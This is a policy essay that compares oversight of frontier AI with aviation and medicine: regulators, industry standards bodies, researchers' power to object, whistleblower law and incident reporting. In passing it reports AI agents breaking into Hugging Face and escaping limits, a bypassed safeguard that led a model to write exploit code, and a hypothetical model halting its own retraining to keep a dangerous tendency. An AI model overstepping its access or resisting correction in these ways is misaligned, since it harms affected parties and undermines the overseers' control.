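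| California, New York and Illinois | Require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models that developers volunteer | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advise the president | No |
| US Commerce Department | Impose export controls | Yes, as it did in June 2026 |

The European Commission has the clearest legal authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can act once a model is on the market, but it doesn't approve models in advance as the FAA approves aircraft. The maximum fine for a large developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, that would be about $2 billion, less than the company must pay in two weeks for computing and other commitments. The power to withdraw a model from the whole EU is therefore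 probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The American state laws are weaker. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which analyzes state bills up to June 2026, reports that the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws can make a careless developer match its rivals' practices, but they rarely require more of developers that are already careful. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. Even these laws may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would override state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global (2026). The bill would also set up federal oversight of advanced developers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

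The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the federal government's main expertise in testing models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) explains that CAISI works through voluntary agreements, which by May it had with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which describes a liaison better than an overseer. In June an executive order told federal agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models. Tech Policy Press (2026) judged that the order went further than any previous federal intervention in the industry, though it remained formally voluntary.

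President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend federal action, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. Its charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which suggests it won't propose a new regulator. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The FAA once had a similar double role, promoting aviation as well as regulating it, until Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

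The US government has taken a frontier model off the market only once, and it used a law written for physical goods. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, they asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Days after the launch, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, under export controls, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide overnight. Both models returned two weeks later, TechCentral reports, after a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules or protocol. Anthropic argued that weaker rival models could do the same thing, and that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

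The US government can quickly halt a release, but no published standard specifies when it will. Developers therefore can't design their models to comply, and they can't easily tell whether the government is responding to a danger or acting on a grudge. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the order had become a tool the government could use against any company that "becomes inconvenient". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials had to improvise again over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

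Other countries may add more regulators. Australia announced on 10 November that it would create one specifically for frontier AI. Developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluations and would face "significant penalties" for breaking the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't published a draft law or defined which companies the law would cover.

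### An FAA for AI

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains the proposal closest to aviation's system. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, because Amodei thought rules written before the risks were clear would impose useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, outside testers would have to examine every sufficiently large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could be a federal agency like the FAA or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

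Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research, so a university or a small start-up would be exempt.

The best argument for Amodei's agency is that it would bind unwilling developers, who may well be the ones that most need it. If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals could take its customers, but caution would no longer put a company at a disadvantage if a regulator held every developer to the same standard. A statute would not necessarily give the government a new kind of power over AI companies, since the Fable 5 episode showed that it can already shut down a model. Amodei's law would restrict that power to four risks and include safeguards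 against political favouritism.

A powerful regulator can still make mistakes, and established companies can benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits well. He also thinks the aviation model may not be strict enough for later systems, which could be more like nuclear materials than aircraft.

Congress has not created such an agency, and the White House seems unlikely to ask for one. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". OpenAI's rival proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, includes an outside evaluator that cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

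### A brokerage regulator for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would rather start with an industry-funded body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The US government would back the new body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

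Hassabis makes a good argument about timing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He puts AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities "only a few short years away", and Congress could easily take that long to pass a law. An industry-funded body could start sooner, pay enough to hire people who would otherwise build the models, and replace tests as soon as they became outdated. Starting with voluntary tests would also show which ones work before anyone wrote them into law, which partly answers Amodei's old worry about premature rules. A published protocol would have given Anthropic a way to fix the flaw in Fable 5 without a sudden order to shut it down.

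The American nuclear industry offers some support for this idea. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them privately. Operators take these grades seriously because the grades affect insurance premiums and other operators see them. But a federal regulator with the power to shut plants down backs the institute.

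FINRA relies on government power too. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the same point about international standards for banks and against money laundering. He thinks those standards worked because breaking them carried real penalties, and he calls a voluntary standard "only a suggestion".

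Hassabis has got further than Amodei, at least in winning support. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed his plan within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It doesn't seem to have opened yet.

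Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*). The same article says that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be included in the first round of evaluations, and that nobody had settled how the companies' new body would share testing with CAISI.

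Nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have either. Even agreeing on a common pace may break antitrust law, because the companies are competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want an exemption, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

The body the companies were planning in September would therefore have been like FINRA, but without compulsory membership or a government supervisor. FINRA can discipline anyone largely because it has both, so the transfer would be superficial unless the new body had some other source of power. Big customers or insurers might provide it by refusing to deal with developers that lacked the body's approval. Airlines similarly require partners to pass an industry safety audit before selling seats on those partners' flights.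 But such pressure would have little effect on a developer that mainly serves consumers or gives its model away.

### The limits of a single regulator: the 737 MAX

Aviation's single regulator had nearly every power that Amodei wants an AI regulator to have, and it still approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

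The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf but were paid by Boeing. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA could never hire enough people to repeat all their work. But Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and FAA officials who needed to know about the change didn't. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it. The FAA could have refused approval, but it depended on Boeing for the information that would have given it a reason to.

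The first crash supplied some of that information. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX within a day, the European Union did so the next day, and the FAA followed a day later. Having more than one regulator helped here, because the others could act when the one closest to the manufacturer hesitated.

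The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the failure. But AI regulators would find delegation even harder to avoid. Hatheway reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. An agency that had to judge a new model within 30 days would be tempted to rely on the developer's own tests. Amodei's authorised private testers would be more independent than Boeing's employees, as long as developers couldn't choose the most lenient one.

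### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard. A helicopter route crossed the approach to one runway and left at most 75 feet between helicopters and landing planes. A similar near miss occurred in 2013. In 2023 the FAA turned down a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport. WTOP reported these findings from the accident board's hearing in January 2026, where its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, called the crash "100% preventable".

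Part of the problem was fragmentation. The Army and the FAA weren't sharing all their safety data, and Army pilots often didn't know they had been in a near miss. But the FAA designs the routes, employs the controllers and enforces the safety rules, so it could have acted on most of the warnings by itself. Homendy said the warnings got stuck in the "bureaucracy of a very large organization". Even when one agency does several jobs, the person who knows about a danger may be unable to reach the person who can remove it, because they may work in different departments.

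In this case the FAA was also supervising its own air traffic control. It separated helicopters from planes soon after the crash, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. An AI agency could face a similar conflict if the government helped build the models the agency was supposed to judge, or came to rely on them for defence.

These three crashes count against the claim that a single regulator would be enough for AI, because an agency can have full authority and still fail if it lacks independent knowledge or doesn't act on a warning. They don't show that aviation would be safer with a dozen competing regulators. The collision was the deadliest plane crash in the United States since 2001, so the system has usually worked.

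### Five developers or six thousand hospitals

Frontier AI should be much easier to oversee than American medicine. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, whereas CAISI had agreements with five AI developers. An agency with 100 inspectors could station 20 at each developer, but in medicine each inspector would have to cover 60 hospitals. An AI regulator's orders would also take effect faster, as the overnight shutdown of Fable 5 showed, because a health regulator has to change how people work in thousands of operating theatres.

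Having only five developers to oversee is a real advantage for AI regulators, and it makes fragmentation much less excusable than in medicine, where no authority could easily watch everyone. But the FAA has even fewer large aircraft makers to oversee, only one of which, Boeing, is American, and that didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. It may have made the FAA less willing to act, because grounding Boeing's main product would hurt a whole industry. A government that sees its AI developers as essential to competing with China would have a similar reason to hesitate. Inspectors also learn what is normal by comparing many organisations, and with five developers they would have little to compare.

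The number of developers also may not stay small. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek are approaching the frontier, and Zhipu has publicly released the weights of its latest model, so no authority can recall it. If training becomes cheaper, companies that spend less than Anthropic's threshold could build models as dangerous as those the threshold was meant to cover. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but he hasn't explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

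## Professional autonomy and the power to object

A regulator can order a company to adopt a safety practice, but employees have to carry it out, and somebody has to speak up when it isn't working. When neither happens in a hospital, people often blame doctors' autonomy, which may mean any of three things. *Individual discretion* is a worker's freedom to decide how to do the job. *Professional self-regulation* is a profession's right to set its own standards and discipline its members. *Corporate freedom* is a company's freedom from outside direction.

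Strong self-regulation by a profession can reduce the freedom of the organizations that employ its members. For example, a doctor can refuse when her hospital asks for something her profession forbids.

| | Hospital doctors | Airline pilots | Researchers at frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual discretion | Wide, including over when a standard procedure applies | Narrow, except in emergencies | Fairly wide over methods, little over whether to release a model |
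| Professional self-regulation | Strong | Weak, because the government licenses pilots and sets the rules | Almost none |
| Employer's corporate freedom | Limited by licensing and payment rules | Very limited | Wide, especially in the United States |

### Doctors' discretion, rank and duties

Doctors have good reason to want discretion, because patients vary far more than flights do. But the doctor who wants to make an exception usually also decides whether it is justified. In an emergency, an American airline captain may break any flight rule to the extent necessary, but the FAA can then demand a written explanation. A surgeon who skips a checklist step often doesn't have to explain it to anyone.

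Rank is a separate obstacle, because it stops others from questioning the doctor's decision. Shoja and colleagues call hierarchy a major barrier to progress in health care. They cite a meta-analysis by O'Dea and others, which found that aviation-style team training had a substantial short-term effect on what staff knew and did but a smaller one on their attitudes. The reason may be that nurses learned how to challenge surgeons, but surgeons still disliked being challenged.

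Senior staff can also avoid a practice that everyone else has to learn. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of notes by Raemon, who helps run the web forum LessWrong, describes a safety programme at an American hospital group. Induction courses, team meetings and safety coaches taught staff to report unusual events. Doctors had no formal training in reporting, and most told a nurse, who filed the report for them. The group claimed that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years, which Raemon found hard to believe.

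But doctors' professional status also protects patients. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists the safeguards that come with it: licensing, codes of conduct, ethics committees, sanctions for misconduct, and a duty to promote the patient's interests. On some accounts, doctors must defend those interests even against their own institution. A surgeon who refuses a dangerous operation can cite that duty, and the hospital can't give the job to someone without a licence.

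### What AI developers lacked in 2019, and what has changed

When Mittelstadt wrote, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and a review had found many of them converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He doubted that the principles would work as well in AI as in medicine, because AI development lacked four things:

- common aims and a *fiduciary duty*, meaning a legal duty to put a client's interests first
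- a professional history with shared norms of good conduct
- proven methods for turning principles into daily practice
- strong legal and professional accountability

Large teams from several disciplines build AI systems, so it is hard to trace a fault to one person. A developer may also never learn whom a design choice harmed, whereas a surgeon often sees quickly what an operation did to the patient. Mittelstadt cites research suggesting that people behave less ethically at work when they are far from their potential victims.

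Since 2019, accountability has improved mainly for companies. The EU has new powers, and California now legally requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Companies have also developed methods that barely existed in 2019, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing safety reports with major releases.

Much less has changed for individual researchers. Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, and no professional board can ban a reckless researcher from the field. Researchers also don't owe users anything like a doctor's duty to a patient. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't create such a duty, because members of the public can't sue its directors for neglecting their interests.

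Mittelstadt was judging ethical principles rather than checklists. His comparison favors medicine less when applied to safety practices, because medicine had everything on his list and still struggled to adopt aviation's methods. Professional status helped doctors resist both their managers and the checklist. AI researchers can't rely on it to resist either managers or safety practices.

### Craft pride or corporate freedom?

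Researchers' pride in their own judgement is probably not the main barrier, because many of them have asked for help in creating outside control. In July 2026 more than a thousand signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

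Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count of signatures by employer, using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Employer | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Most employees therefore didn't sign, though many don't do research and many may never have been asked. The letter isn't strong evidence of dissent either. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it, so signing took little courage. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have just wanted privacy.

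Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatures. Mowshowitz is probably right, but the compromise shows that the signatories are far from being a profession, since they could agree that the industry may need a way to slow down but not on what a responsible researcher should refuse to do.

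Pride does play some part. Mowshowitz says in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that much of Anthropic expects to muddle through because it considers itself better run than its rivals. That is one commentator's impression, but David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, made a related complaint about the industry. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that companies' culture needed attention as well as their rules.

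Corporate freedom still looks like the larger barrier, because companies make the expensive decisions and try to influence who can overrule them. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill on stopping dangerous training. Under the draft, the commerce secretary would have to approve each case personally and convince a single federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. An order to stop training would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. States would lose the power to halt a model on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

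Anthropic has reason to want limits on stop orders after the government's improvised shutdown of Fable 5, and the draft bill would leave export controls in place. But a catastrophic risk may be serious long before anyone can prove it is imminent. As Wiblin describes it, the bill would also give developers much more protection than the regulator Amodei proposed in public would.

If the main problem is how much freedom companies have, teaching researchers to be humbler won't solve it. A surgeon can single-handedly make the checklist ineffective in an operating theatre, but a researcher at a frontier developer usually can't decide whether the company releases a model.

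### Who can stop a training run?

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises research on organisations, such as nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, that run dangerous technology with few accidents. In these organisations, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Michigan's intensive-care nurses had a limited version of this power.

Frontier developers have kept the formal decision near the top. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could reverse them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither document gave ordinary employees the right to halt a run. In the summer of 2026, Altman said OpenAI had been forced to pause its training after its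 agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A developer could let any employee halt a large run for a few hours and require a small group, including somebody from outside the project, to decide whether to resume. Employees could then raise an alarm without first having to persuade the chief executive. The time limit matters because false alarms could be frequent. If each of 1,000 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly halting the run in a given month, it would stop by mistake about once a month on average. Brief halts would make those mistakes tolerable.

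Raemon argues that a formal right to stop isn't enough. Some developers hope to proceed cautiously by using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Raemon says this can work only if somebody asks before every step whether the next system is safe to run, and if an indefinite pause is a real option. Everyone with power over the project, including the engineers who do the hardest thinking, must also treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

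Ordinary features of office life make it difficult to pause dangerous work. Warning signs may be subtle, and people are slow to notice facts that would ruin their plans. When a project stops, its staff need other work, or they will worry about losing their jobs and press for a restart. They may also quietly continue the dangerous work. Researchers who disagree with a pause can resign and take their ideas to a less careful competitor, so management can't simply impose caution on them.

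Raemon concludes that organisational safety has to be among a developer's top three priorities. He admits he can't prove this and bases it on his own experience of trying to change organisations. His more specific claim, that a company should plan what its staff will do during a pause, is much easier to accept. An outsider could check whether a company has done this by asking to see the plan. The halts of 2026 lasted weeks, so they didn't test whether a developer could keep its researchers through an indefinite one.

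### What protects an employee who objects?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

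California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fixed this. Employees responsible for managing serious safety risks may now report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, bans retaliation for such reports and contracts that prevent them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

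The statute also helps employees with the hardest part of a retaliation case, proving why the company acted. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

But the protection is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from one of a few listed causes, such as a model evading its developer's control. An employee may have to estimate how many people could be killed or seriously injured before she knows whether the law protects her. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

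The law also omits contractors, whom developers often hire to attack their models to find weaknesses. An early version included them, but amendments removed them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which Anthropic earned about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If she reports the danger to the state's attorney general, he has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law, according to LawAI.

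A dispute at OpenAI suggests that some safety concerns fall outside these rules. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, harm that affects children one at a time probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

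OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI did not identify the information or the organisation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had dismissed the researchers for leaking secrets or for warning about a danger. A company does need to protect some secrets, including its model weights. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to a private organisation, however serious the danger.

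Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, thinks the dismissals show the risks of letting developers police themselves (Koch, 2026, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). We can't conclude from the disputed facts that OpenAI retaliated, but the dismissals can still discourage other employees from objecting, because they have to guess how the company would treat them.

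A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect contractors and former employees and cover a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

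Employees could also protect one another. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that leading researchers are so scarce that a developer would have to negotiate if a dozen threatened to leave. US labour law protects even two employees who act together over working conditions, which could include the staffing of safety teams or the automation of their own jobs. Employees who strike over other safety issues can lose that protection, but the company would still find them hard to replace. The law also excludes supervisors, so it may not cover some of the people best placed to stop a dangerous project.

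Because their skills are scarce, AI researchers may have some of the power that doctors get from their licences. Their power is less dependable because it varies with how much the company needs them and whether their colleagues will object too, whereas every doctor has a duty to patients.

### When AI agents do the research

That power could shrink as AI takes over research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is a rough guide, because people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

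Suppose an agent chooses an experiment, writes the code, runs it and recommends a change to the next model. A procedure borrowed from aviation could limit the discretion of the agent, of the researcher who supervises it, or of the manager who decides what it may do.

With AI agents, a developer can replace much of the procedure with software. If an agent has no password for the systems it must not touch, the developer doesn't have to persuade it to stay out of them. Agents also have no professional status to defend, and the developer can record everything they do. This is an advantage over medicine, although the escapes of 2026 showed that agents sometimes find ways around such limits.

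The supervisor's position is more worrying. If she oversees 20 agents and each asks for approval four times an hour, she has 45 seconds for each decision, even if she does nothing else. She will probably approve most requests out of habit. The procedure should also limit the manager who decides how many agents one person supervises, what the agents are allowed to do and how quickly the work must move. These decisions determine whether the supervisor has any real discretion.

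AI agents could perhaps raise some objections too. Dietterich proposed in 2018 that AI systems should monitor the human organisation for problems such as overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations when they detect them. Unlike an employee, an agent wouldn't have to fear for its career. But stopping isn't always safe. A model being retrained to remove a dangerous tendency could halt the training to keep that tendency. It would be safer to let agents suspend their own work and alert a person, but not block changes to themselves.

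The person who receives the alert still needs the authority to act on it. She may also have less influence than researchers do today, because a company whose AI agents do most of the research loses less if she resigns.

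## Incident reporting

An employee who raises an alarm may prevent an accident at her own company, and incident reporting is meant to help other companies avoid the same accident. Reporting can be compulsory or voluntary. Under compulsory reporting, an organisation must notify an authority of certain serious events, partly so that the authority can hold it to account. Voluntary reporting invites people to describe mistakes and near misses that nobody else would otherwise hear about. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction between formal notices to a government body and the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

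Aviation has both kinds, but other industries have mostly tried to copy the voluntary one.

### How NASA collects pilots' mistakes

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's pilots.

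The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, dispatcher or flight attendant describes what happened on a form. A detachable strip carries the reporter's name and contact details.
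2. At least two analysts, who are experienced aviation professionals, read the report. They set aside accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. If they spot an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask questions. The system is therefore confidential rather than anonymous, since NASA needs to know for a while who the reporter is.
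4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. It deletes the names of people and airlines from the report, keeps only the month and year of the event, and gives the time only to within a quarter of a day.
5. The report goes into a public database, and NASA prints some of the most instructive ones in a monthly newsletter.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using the report against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, a pilot who can use the stamped strip to prove that she reported it within ten days avoids the fine or suspension, but the violation still goes on her record. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot to be unqualified. It also doesn't cover pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

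The FAA gives up very little by waiving some penalties for honest mistakes, and in return it learns about hazards it probably would have missed. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it does not protect against a passenger's lawsuit.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The reports are useful for finding out how things go wrong, but their number doesn't measure how often, because people choose what to report and some report mainly to get the waiver. The number could double because there were twice as many hazards or because people became more willing to report them.

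Incident reports may not need to go to a separate body. Since the late 1990s many airlines have run their own schemes, in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reads the reports. The FAA has agreed in advance how it will treat people who come forward. They probably mainly need to be able to predict what will happen to them, and NASA's independence was one way to achieve that.

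### What hospitals copied

In 2000 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose hospitals later ran the team training described above, agreed with NASA to build a medical version of the aviation reporting system. Any staff member could send NASA a report, and NASA would remove the names and look for hazards. The medical system copied the aviation one about as closely as possible, and NASA ran both.

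The reporting system NASA ran for the VA seems to have drawn far fewer reports than the VA's own internal system, and it eventually closed. Two differences from aviation may explain this. First, the FAA can waive penalties for people who report, but the VA couldn't offer the same protection because state boards license doctors and nurses. Staff who reported to NASA got confidentiality but no waiver of the penalty they might fear most. Second, staff had a better alternative. A nurse who told her own hospital that two drugs had nearly identical labels might see somebody move one of them the same week, whereas NASA had no way to move it. If this explanation is right, the NASA system failed partly because the VA's internal system was good, and its failure was not much of a loss for patient safety.

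Congress addressed the fear of lawsuits in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send reports to patient safety organizations. Lawyers generally can't obtain the material a hospital prepares for these organizations, but they can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical record. The Act therefore protects the analysis of a mistake but not the facts. This distinction has been hard to maintain. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold records that the state's constitution entitled patients to see.

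*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2016) argues that health care copied aviation's practice of collecting incident reports but not the way aviation uses them. Hospitals told staff to report everything, which produced more reports than anyone could investigate. Managers then treated the number of reports as a measure of safety or openness, though it is a poor measure of either. Airlines use reports mainly to decide what to investigate, and they employ people to do the investigating and get changes made.

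The volume of reports alone makes Macrae's case plausible. By the late 2010s England's national system was receiving about two million reports a year. If an analyst spent just 20 minutes on each, the health service would need more than 400 full-time analysts to read them, before anybody investigated or fixed anything. Most of the reports described events that did little or no harm, and many described the same kinds of event, such as falls, so the health service would learn very little from another thousand reports of falls.

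By the definition used here, England's system was at least partly a superficial transfer. Hospitals copied the form and the database but did not add experts to choose a few reports and follow them up. The system did still sometimes lead to national safety alerts.

### What AI developers have to report

AI law has started with compulsory reporting, and the definitions leave out most of what has gone wrong so far.

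| Rule | Deadline | Events covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" |
| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | "Serious incidents" |
| US federal law | None | None specific to AI |

California's statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if somebody is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the statute defines very narrowly. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

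*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of the known escapes has clearly met this definition. California officials said that even the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance institute GovAI. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines, but these apply only to events that the law covers.

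The EU's definition is broader but still uncertain. A serious incident has to involve death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The European Commission says that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, even though it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

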